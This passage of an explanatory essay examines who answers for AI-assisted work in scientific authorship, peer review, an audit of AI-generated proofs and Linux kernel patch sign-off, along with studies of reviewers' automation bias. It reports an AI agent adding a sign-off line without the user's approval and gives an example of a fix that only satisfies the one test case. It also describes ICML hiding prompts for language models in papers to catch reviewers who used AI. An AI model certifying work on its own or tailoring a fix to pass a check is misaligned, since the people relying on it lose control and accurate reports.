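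Dead authors complicate the argument. Journals list scientists who died before publication, though they can't respond, correct anything or be punished. Editors accept this because living co-authors can, which suggests that readers need only one answerable author. But then someone might ask why an AI system couldn't also be listed beside a living author. The best reply is probably that the dead scientist had a reputation and a career that depended on doing the work properly, and no current AI system does.

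### Five thousand authors and one guarantor

In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass. The paper had 5,154 authors, whose names took up 24 of its 33 pages. No author could have checked more than a small part of the work, yet ICMJE would expect each of them to have "full confidence" in the accuracy and integrity of the others' contributions. For most of them, that confidence must have meant trusting the collaboration's internal review.

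In 1997 Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed a remedy for papers that no single author can vouch for. They suggested replacing authors with contributors, whose tasks the paper would list, and guarantors, who would answer for the whole. The *BMJ*, another medical journal, adopted a version of this. Its guarantor must accept full responsibility for the work, have had access to the data and have controlled the decision to publish. The ICMJE requires less of a corresponding author, who mainly deals with the journal and passes questions on.

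A guarantor can vouch for data they have never seen. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in about 96,000 patients with Covid-19. The data came from Surgisphere, a company run by one of the four authors. When readers doubted the data, the company refused to hand it over for an independent audit, and the other three authors retracted the paper 13 days after publication because they could no longer vouch for the source of the data. They behaved well by ICMJE's fourth criterion, since they responded and corrected the record, but they had put their names to data that none of them had verified. *The Lancet* now expects more than one author to have accessed and verified the data, and ICMJE's 2026 revision has a new section on authors' access to data.

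A guarantor for AI-produced work would be in much the same position as those three authors. The usual rule already makes the human authors answerable for the whole paper, so naming a guarantor would mainly settle which of them has to check it. It would also be useful to list in the paper which parts the guarantor had checked.

### The case for naming the AI

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, reversed the usual rule by requiring every paper to have an AI system as its lead author. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, organised it with colleagues. AI systems wrote the first round of reviews, then people made the final selection, accepting 48 of more than 300 submissions.

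The organisers argued that since most venues forbid AI authors, researchers whose AI systems do most of the work have to hide or understate it, and nobody can then study how good such work is. This argument has some merit, since Ye describes the same incentive among Chinese journalists, who used AI for drafting and summarising but kept quiet about it because colleagues might think them lazy. A byline with only human names also gives readers a false account of who did what if an AI system had the idea and did the analysis.

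However, this is an argument about credit, and the journals' rule is mainly about accountability. People submitted the papers to Agents4Science, and a reader who found an error in one would have had to take it up with them. Rennie's scheme could give both sides most of what they want by listing the AI system among the contributions and naming a person as guarantor. ICMJE already encourages journals to publish what each author contributed, so these statements would only need to describe the AI's part as fully as a person's.

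### How often authors disclose

Researchers use AI in papers far more often than they disclose it. A team led by Weixin Liang at Stanford estimated from changes in word frequencies that language models had modified about 22% of the sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu at Peking University searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use. If only a fifth of those papers had used AI, about 0.5% of the ones that used it would have disclosed it.

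Some undisclosed use of AI is within the rules. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools*, for example, does not require authors to disclose using a language model to correct grammar or tighten their own text. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery no longer requires authors to disclose AI writing, only AI use in the research itself. It now puts more weight on authors' responsibility for what they submit. Two medical journals, by contrast, now require an AI disclosure statement in every published manuscript and promise that there will be no "penalty" for using AI, according to *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

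That promise may be hard to keep, because reviewers and readers will form their own opinions of a paper that a model helped write. The computing association's rule seems more realistic for writing, where readers would learn as little from a routine disclosure as judges do. Readers do need the disclosure for analysis, because they can't repeat a method that the paper leaves out.

### Fabricated references in accepted papers

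Invented sources appear in scientific papers, as they do in court filings and consultants' reports, and peer review doesn't reliably remove them. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It reported at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 of the papers, about 1%.

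GPTZero had an interest in finding a problem that its product solves. This conflict of interest matters less than usual because anyone can check whether the listed works exist. It matters more for borderline cases, such as a real paper listed with the wrong authors, which could be a human mistake. The conference replied, much as Deloitte had in Australia, that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

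Zhao and colleagues, whom Dougherty and Kiesler cite, give a much larger count. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online collections and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained about 147,000 hallucinated citations. Not all of the 111 million references date from 2025, so dividing 147,000 by 111 million would understate that year's rate. Dougherty and Kiesler, who edit journals and run conferences, are building a tool to check references before papers go to reviewers. This is sensible, since a machine can check whether a reference exists.

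### Penalties

arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has told authors since January 2023 that each of them takes full responsibility for all of a paper's contents, however they were generated. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty. Authors whose paper contains undeniable evidence that nobody checked the AI output, such as an invented reference or a leftover remark from the chatbot, face a one-year ban. After that, they can post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

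The penalty targets the failure to check rather than the use of AI, which seems right. Whether it should fall on every author is less clear. arXiv's wording makes a co-author who had nothing to do with the references as responsible as the one who pasted them in. Applied literally, it would ban all 5,154 physicists listed on the Higgs paper for one invented reference. Under ICMJE's criterion, that co-author could meet their obligations by helping to correct the references.

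Polar Research rejects a paper without the possibility of reconsideration if reviewers find hallucinated references, unless the authors can show that the references are real. Journals should retract work when accountability is uncertain under COPE's new retraction guidelines, as Library Learning Space (2025) summarises them. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* adds that the guidelines count undisclosed AI involvement as misrepresentation, in the same list as fraud and identity theft. An undisclosed AI-drafted introduction could therefore lead to retraction at one journal and break no rule at another.

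### Ten proofs and eighteen reports

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said that an internal model had produced the arguments, that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and that the model had then translated the results into Lean, a proof-checking program. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined what human reviewers had established by 27 August. It covered 18 reports on individual chapters, and no confirmed substantive error in a main result remained.

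| Chapter | Reports | What the reviews left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Reviewers recalculated a central constant but did not derive every estimate afresh |
| 2 | 2 | Some steps need a specialist in representation theory |
| 3 | 2 | Conventions and nested parameters need careful matching |
| 4 | 1 | Nobody has duplicated the one review |
| 5 | 3 | The proofs look right, but the claims of novelty need separate judgment |
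| 6 | 1 | The reviewers withdrew their main objection |
| 7 | 2 | Some calculations remain abbreviated |
| 8 | 2 | Several analytic steps are too compressed to verify |
| 9 | 1 | Nobody has duplicated the one review |
| 10 | 2 | One calculation that the manuscript calls "direct" needs its steps shown |

In the audit, a report counts as a human-accountable assessment if an identifiable person owns its final judgment and has checked the mathematics deeply enough to support it. An AI system may have done most of the analysis, provided the person independently checked and adopted it. The person owns only what they checked. A reviewer of Chapter 1 can answer for the constant, about 0.6044, and for the consistency of the argument, but has said they can't answer for every estimate. Nobody in the record owns the claim that all ten proofs are correct. The 18 reports don't represent 18 independent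 reviewers, and a report stays unclassified if the archive doesn't show how much AI its reviewer used.

The two reports on Chapter 8 show why this precision matters. One recommended minor revision, while the other gave no counterexample but recommended major revision because the manuscript skipped too much for anyone to verify the argument independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified rather than averaging the two recommendations.

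In Chapter 6, the mistake was in the review. An early audit found what looked like an error in a condition about the probability of failure. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned failure into success. The objection was valid only for the altered formula, which wasn't in OpenAI's manuscript. The reviewers publicly withdrew the objection and explained why, as ICMJE's fourth criterion requires of authors.

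Some of the best support came from mathematicians who weren't reviewing the proofs. A later preprint by Song claims a stronger version of the hardness result in Chapter 7. If Song's result is correct and uses the same definitions, it implies the OpenAI conclusion even if the original proof has a flaw.

Sienicki and Sienicki say that they are not independent. They organised the review project, took part in the Chapter 6 audit, and used generative AI to help write the article. One of them is affiliated with the organisation that provided the project's ethics and assessment form. Their article is good evidence of what the reviewers said they checked, but weaker evidence of how well they checked it.

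### When AI drafts the review

Most reviewers are anonymous to authors and readers, so only the editors can hold them to account. Some reviewers now let AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated in November 2025 that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Readers can't identify an AI-written review by looking it up, as they can an invented reference, so the estimate is only as reliable as the detector.

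Conferences have responded in opposite ways. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned language models from any part of review writing in 2025, even translation. A reviewer suspected of breaking the ban could have their own submissions rejected. In the same year, ICLR used AI to comment on reviews that people had already written, so reviewers, like the radiologists at vRad, had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's feedback. If a reviewer complained that a paper was unsuitable for the conference, the tool might prompt them to explain why. Reviewers were free to ignore it. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, reviewers revised about a quarter of them, and the feedback made reviews clearer and more informative.

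ICML, another machine-learning conference, tried both a strict and a permissive policy in 2026. Under the strict policy, reviewers agreed not to use AI, and ICML hid prompts for language models in the papers to catch those who did. Ye reports that it then rejected hundreds of submissions by the offending reviewers, so their co-authors lost papers over reviews they had never seen. Under the permissive policy, reviewers could use AI to understand a paper or polish their wording, but were supposed to do the critical assessment themselves. Hidden prompts can't enforce that distinction, because they show only that a reviewer gave the paper to a model.

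ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells reviewers to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, and not to upload a manuscript to a system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have explicitly agreed. An editor who wants to know whether the reviewer can answer for the judgment has to ask. One or two questions about the most serious objection would usually be enough, such as where in the paper the problem occurs and what result would have changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who had raised the Chapter 6 objection would have had to open the original manuscript to answer, and would have seen the missing bar.

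## Signing off code for an open-source project

An open-source maintainer decides which changes go into part of a freely licensed program. A journal editor knows who the anonymous reviewers are, but a maintainer often knows only the name and email address that a contributor chose to give. Anyone who sends a change, or patch, to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ends its description with a line containing "Signed-off-by", their name and their email address. This attestation is unusually limited, because contributors vouch only for their right to submit the code, not for whether it works.

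### What the line certifies

A contributor who adds the line makes the statement in the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text that many other projects also use. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the text's four clauses.

| Clause | What the contributor certifies |
|---|---|
| (a) | They created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence |
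| (b) | It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, which lets them submit the modified version |
| (c) | Somebody else who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them directly, and they haven't changed it |
| (d) | They understand that the contribution is public and that the record of it, including their personal details, will last indefinitely |

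Clause (d) of the Developer Certificate of Origin always applies, along with one of the other three, and contributors don't have to specify which. The Linux Foundation describes the certificate as a one-way statement, neither a contract nor a licence. None of the clauses concerns testing, security or quality.

The kernel developers adopted the certificate in 2004 because of a lawsuit in which SCO Group, a software company, claimed that Linux contained its code. The kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds (2004), in *[RFD] Explicitly documenting patch submission*, complained that refuting such claims had meant searching mailing-list archives from 1992. Developers could show that one file was original partly because its first version had such bad bugs. Torvalds wanted a record that would spare them this work. The next day, LinuxDevices' *Linux kernel hackers must now sign patches* (2004) described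 the new sign-off line as a digital signature. It is only typed text, and Torvalds had written that the scheme was "not about proving authorship".

### From contributor to maintainer

Most patches reach Torvalds through several people. A contributor signs off on a patch and sends it to the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, who adds a second sign-off below the first and passes it to the maintainer of a larger part, and so on. Each person usually knows the one before. Torvalds considered this path more important than the original author, because when a bug appeared he wanted to reach the people who had approved the code, and the author might have disappeared. Companies could have a designated employee sign off on patches written by others.

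Torvalds can therefore use maintainers' sign-offs to see whom to contact about a problem, which goes beyond what the certificate covers. But the sign-offs don't always mean approval. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed a change to the kernel's documentation on AI. Three developers added "Reviewed-by" lines, which, unlike sign-offs, are claims to have examined the patch. The documentation's maintainer, Corbet, then added his sign-off below Brauner's and sent the patch round for comment. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, explained that he was still "nervous about applying it" because he didn't think it was his role to set such policy.

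### Where the code came from

Contributors can certify clause (a) from memory when they write a patch from scratch, but not when they ask a language model for it. The model learned from published code under many licences and may reproduce some of it without identifying the source.

Light editing might make the contributor a part-creator under clause (a), but they would still need the right to submit the rest. Clause (b) allows for some honest ignorance, but a contributor who doesn't know what the earlier work was can hardly have a belief about its licence. Clause (c) doesn't help either, since a model is not a person who has certified anything.

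The law is unsettled too. In 2025 LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, warned that accepting AI-generated code could expose the kernel to another lawsuit like SCO's if somebody had a copyright claim on that code. It expected courts around the world to take years to settle the question. Some generated code may also have no copyright owner. In that case nobody could sue over the copying, but the kernel's licence, the GPL, might not bind people who reused those lines, because it works by attaching conditions to copyrighted code.

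The copyright risk depends on the patch. When a model adds a missing length check, it writes two lines that any programmer might have written. In 2004, Torvalds was relaxed about spelling fixes and trivial one-liners because they contain no new work. A complete driver for a new device is riskier, since the model may have learned from a similar driver under an incompatible licence. Software can search published code for matching passages, but it would miss a copy with enough changes, and a match doesn't show who copied whom.

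If somebody makes a claim, the project will have less evidence than it had against SCO, because code a model produces in finished form has no early drafts with telling mistakes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* partly makes up for this by asking contributors to include the prompts if a few prompts generated most of the code, or a summary if the session was long. The prompts could show that nobody asked the model to copy a particular program, but not what the model drew on.

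### Whether the contributor understands it

The certificate covers only the right to submit code, so contributors can truthfully sign it for code they don't understand. Understanding the code doesn't establish that right, since a model may have copied it from somebody else. The kernel's guidelines deal with understanding separately: "You are expected to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit." If contributors can't, maintainers may reject the patches "without detailed review".

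It is hard to say how much understanding is enough. In October 2026 Torvalds used AI tools to make sense of a bug in code he found too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more, all dating from 2013, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). After 35 years on the project, he could presumably judge whether the AI's explanation made sense. If a newcomer submitted the same fixes and test results, a maintainer would have to ask questions to find out whether the newcomer could judge it too.

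### One patch through the process

Suppose a contributor asks an AI agent to look for bugs in an old network driver. The agent reports that a malformed packet can make the driver read past the end of a buffer, the block of memory that holds the packet. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, sets out what should happen next.

The agent notes which version of the code it examined and tries to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. If the bug no longer looks real, the agent stops. Otherwise it writes a fix, builds the kernel and runs the reproducer again. The fix must not add build warnings, and it must pass checkpatch.pl, a program that looks mainly for breaches of the kernel's style rules. The agent then describes the problem and the solution in a message, with a "Fixes" line that identifies the change that introduced the bug, but leaves out the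 sign-off. A script finds the right maintainers. If the agent couldn't test the fix, perhaps because nobody had the hardware, it has to say so, and it must never send anything itself.

These are mostly mechanical checks, and a bad fix can pass them. If the reproducer sends a packet of 2,000 bytes, the agent could make the driver discard packets of exactly that length. That packet would no longer crash the driver, but one of 2,001 bytes still would. A proper fix would compare each packet's stated length with the size of the buffer. The contributor has to notice the difference, because the kernel's rule makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the generated code and complying with the licence. The rule includes no method for checking whether a model has copied something.

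After this review the contributor adds the sign-off, explains what the AI tool did and sends the patch. The driver's maintainer can treat it like any other patch, ask the contributor for more tests or an explanation, or reject it outright. If satisfied, the maintainer signs off too and sends the patch on towards Torvalds.

An AI agent might sign off on code without asking the contributor. Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel developer at Nvidia, tested one that added a "Signed-off-by" line without the user's explicit approval, according to Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents*. He proposed adding a file that would direct agents to the kernel's rules, and both agents he tested followed the rules once they had the file. Contributors can also automate the line by adding "-s" to the command that records a change. Many projects have a bot that rejects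 patches without a sign-off, but it can't detect whether a person decided to sign.

### Banning AI code or allowing it

Some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether. NetBSD, another operating system, has banned it since 2024, and System76 bans AI content in COSMIC, its desktop software, according to a Russian news report, *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) claims that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions over poor quality, copyright and licensing, but it gives no count. Debian, which packages Linux with thousands of other programs, debated a draft resolution on AI contributions in early 2026. The discussion mostly subsided without a decision, Brockmeier reports in *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*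 (2026).

A ban on AI-written code is the simplest answer to the copyright problem, and it lets a project say that it never knowingly took the risk. But maintainers can't reliably tell from a patch whether a model wrote it, so a ban mainly stops honest contributors, including those who would have checked the output carefully. NetBSD's ban doesn't seem to have hurt its fundraising. The project has raised $120,000 against a target of $50,000, though donors may have had other reasons to give.

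According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Linux kernel maintainers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that a person must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting rule begins "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" and explains that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin.

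The kernel developers introduced an "Assisted-by" line to disclose the AI tool and model used. In March 2026, *[PATCH] docs* proposed wording to warn contributors that omitting the line "may impede the acceptance of your work".

### The end of the "Assisted-by" line

Few contributors used the line. LWN counted it on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in version 7.3 of the kernel, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans. Nobody knows how many changes should have had it, but one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If AI had helped with half of the changes, about one in five of those would have carried the line. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. At least one maintainer was deleting the line from patches before applying them.

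In July Jeff Layton, a developer at Red Hat, proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that compliance was patchy, that the line was free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to know when a patch was AI-assisted so that he could review it as such. He said he could ask anyone he suspected of hiding it, and if they lied, "well, that's on them".

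On 8 October, at an invitation-only meeting in Prague, the maintainers agreed to drop the line. Laurent Pinchart, who runs the software company Ideas on Board, objected that a rule makes clear what the project expects even if some people cheat. Torvalds answered that by the same logic the kernel should ban compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, since anyone who can't write those instructions by hand doesn't really understand the machine. He expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

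This is a good answer to the worry about understanding, but it doesn't address copyright. A compiler translates the contributor's own code, while a language model may bring in somebody else's. If a court ruled that a certain model's output infringes copyright, the kernel developers would need to find the patches containing that output. The "Assisted-by" lines would have identified only some of them, but the maintainers' suggested replacement, disclosing AI use in the cover letter, may be worse. A cover letter is an email that introduces a set of patches, and it normally stays out of the permanent code history. Unless contributors also put the information in the patch descriptions, somebody would have to search old mailing lists, as in the SCO dispute.

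### More patches than maintainers can read

Linux 7.3 had a record 18,533 changes, and many people think AI is one reason. Lorenzo Stoakes, who works at Arm and wrote a book on how Linux manages memory, stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintains. CNews' *Загадили все ядро. Суперкрутой разработчик Linux прекратил работу из-за обилия ИИ-кода* (2026) reports that he blamed the volume of AI-assisted patches and divided the work among four other people. In January he had pushed for a rule aimed at low-quality AI submissions. Torvalds replied that documentation would never stop such submissions, because the people who send them don't label them.

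Bug reports have also become easy to produce. In May Torvalds complained that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security mailing list almost unmanageable. This is why the rules call for a reproducer and a fix, which shift some of the checking to the person reporting the bug. At the Prague meeting Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to expect a flood of patches and reports for about 18 months, after which most of the bugs should be fixed. That seems optimistic, since the patches will introduce new bugs.

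The developers also use AI to review patches. Hackaday reports that they run several models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This could save maintainers a good deal of time on obvious mistakes. But one developer surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) doubted that AI could both write code and review it, because it would miss its own mistakes.

### What a stranger's signature is worth

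A lawyer who signs carelessly can be fined, and a consultancy can be made to return part of its fee, but a volunteer who signs off a bad patch has no professional licence to lose and usually no fee to return. If the code belongs to somebody else, the owner could perhaps sue the contributor, but only after finding them. The Linux kernel used to require contributors to sign off with a real name. Torvalds changed this to "a known identity" to avoid scaring away people who go by another name, but a newcomer can easily abandon a pseudonym.

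The main penalty left is rejection. It deters people who hope to keep contributing, but does little to deter someone who wants just one accepted patch to put on a CV. The maintainer also has to spend time reading a patch before rejecting it, unless it is bad enough to dismiss at a glance.

Kernel developers rely on reputation. Torvalds wrote in 2004 that he trusted patches from Andrew Morton, a senior maintainer, even if he had never heard of the author. If nobody knows the sender, "you have to check the patch anyway". So the maintainer still has to check the quality of a stranger's patch, even if it is signed off. The sign-off helps a little more with copyright, because the maintainer can't easily check that and the stranger has at least made an explicit statement about it.

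A contributor with years of accepted patches has a reputation to lose and will probably still be around when a bug appears. Their record shows how well they write code, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully they check code that a model wrote. To judge that, maintainers will need to see how the contributor's AI-assisted patches turn out.

Torvalds wants maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their AI tools, and says it is time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Version 7.3 had nearly 800 first-time contributors, too many for anyone to get to know. But today's maintainers were once newcomers who learned partly from the people who reviewed their patches. When somebody joked in Prague about a "Not-assisted-by" line, the developer Arnd Bergmann said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Maintainers could instead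 ask first-time contributors a question before reading the whole patch. For the network driver, they might ask what happens to a packet one byte longer than the buffer. Some people would paste the question into a chatbot and send back a correct answer, so asking in a live conversation would work better.

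## Testing whether reviewers really review

Kernel maintainers learn how far to trust a colleague's sign-off by watching that colleague's patches for years. A reader without that history needs to know how often drafts contain a serious error and how often the reviewer catches it. A signature doesn't include this information, and few reviewers could supply it.

### What a signature tells its reader

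Call the share of drafts with a serious error *p*, and the reviewer's catch rate *c*. To keep things simple, suppose each faulty draft has one serious error and the reviewer withholds every draft in which they find it. A share *pc* of all drafts never gets signed, and a share *p*(1 − *c*) is faulty but gets signed anyway. The error rate among signed drafts is then:

*p*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *pc*)

If a reviewer catches 80 of the 100 faulty drafts in a batch of 1,000 and signs the rest, 20 of the 920 signed drafts (2.2%) are faulty.

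| Drafts with a serious error | Catch rate | Signed drafts with a serious error | Errors stopped per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% | 80 |
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 3 |

The reviewer in the second row barely improved on the unsigned drafts. The signed work in the third row is the safest because the AI system made so few errors, even though the reviewer misses most of them. Better AI can make signed work safer while the signature adds less. If the third reviewer stopped reading, the error rate would rise only from 0.7% to 1%, and people might not notice for years.

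Each additional reviewer also costs more per error stopped. If reading a draft costs $50, the first reviewer stops one error for every $625 spent and the third stops one for every $16,700. Spending $16,700 is easily justified to prevent an error that would kill a patient, but not one that would only annoy a client.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a reviewer makes a good draft worse. It also uses a single catch rate, although the same reviewer can be good at catching one kind of error and bad at catching another.

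### Checking figures against a table

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, discusses an experiment that shows how much the catch rate depends on the error. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

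Participants caught 82% of the spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the figures that were wrong under the definitions printed on the screen. With 10% of drafts faulty, those catch rates would leave errors in 2.0% of signed drafts if all the errors were spelling mistakes, and in 7.1% if they all concerned definitions.

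Reviewers also spoiled good work. To recognise that one figure was correct, participants had to know that companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% accepted the figure.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, presumably to avoid the extra work. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%.

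Seeing three correct figures at the start made no difference to how participants handled the rest, though Beck and colleagues had expected it to make them relax. That is mildly reassuring, but seeing three correct figures is not much like seeing six months of good drafts. Attitudes mattered more, since among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation let more errors through.

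### Doctors with wrong advice

The participants received £1.95 each for the task, and professionals might take more care. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the estimates with help from an AI system that made real mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test.

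In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to abandon a wrong answer. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway, because experts who repeat a visual estimate after two weeks don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without AI.

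Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These switches happened 19 times in each half, but the countdown made the resulting estimates worse. They missed the true percentage by 28 points on average, compared with 19 points without it.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Someone relying on a signature needs to know how often reviewers are misled when the AI is wrong, and that rate can be very different. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for lung pathology in which pathologists lost a correct answer by adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. That figure is low mostly because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 were among those 120, pathologists lost a correct answer in about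 one in ten of the observations where the AI was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to separate the two rates. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these cases, which is 35% of the 48 but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

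Physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have judged a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, when a reviewer opens every citation, as courts ask lawyers to do, the wrong answers that get through are those with a source that seems to support them.

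Other researchers have inserted the errors on purpose. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure how far doctors defer to ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results for 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

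One group received AI suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with a serious error in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may be because the second group received fewer correct suggestions, not because the wrong ones misled them.

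*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* has the same limitation. Clinicians using an AI system to diagnose autism were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. The cases the system got wrong may have been harder to diagnose.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Pointing reviewers towards the doubtful cases seems to help. But they may read less carefully when the light is green, and an error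 that all three models missed would get a green light.

Explanations help less reliably. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation of the advice did not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. A quotation with a page number makes the answer easy to check, which three paragraphs of fluent reasoning probably do not, though Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes people defer more.

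### When the bias is weak or absent

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine, and four without. The four without it all tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that resembled their jobs. Most of the nine used online workers, or experts doing something unrelated to their work. The few that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly.

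That is a sensible explanation, but thirteen studies of different systems can't establish it. The physician trials are also evidence against it, since experts there did something close to their own work and still followed wrong advice. Written cases differ from real patients, though, because a wrong answer harms nobody and the doctor can't ask another question.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often refused to switch to a right one. *Man Versus Machine* (2022), by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the contradicting evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came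 from a human specialist. If the AI's evidence were correct, an audit partner who discounted it in this way would sign accounts that needed a larger correction.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that found no sign of specialists copying a chatbot's content. Some specialists saw patients who had first talked to the chatbot, and software could not tell their notes from those of specialists whose patients had not. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't adopt the AI's content directly. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor could accept one wrong detail from the chatbot without changing the note enough for software to detect.

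### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Outside experiments, there are stark figures from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's PxDx system let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

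The software was much simpler than a language model. It compared the treatment with the diagnosis and, if the pair was not on its list of acceptable ones, sent the claim to a doctor for signature. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, adding that 50 claims took ten seconds.

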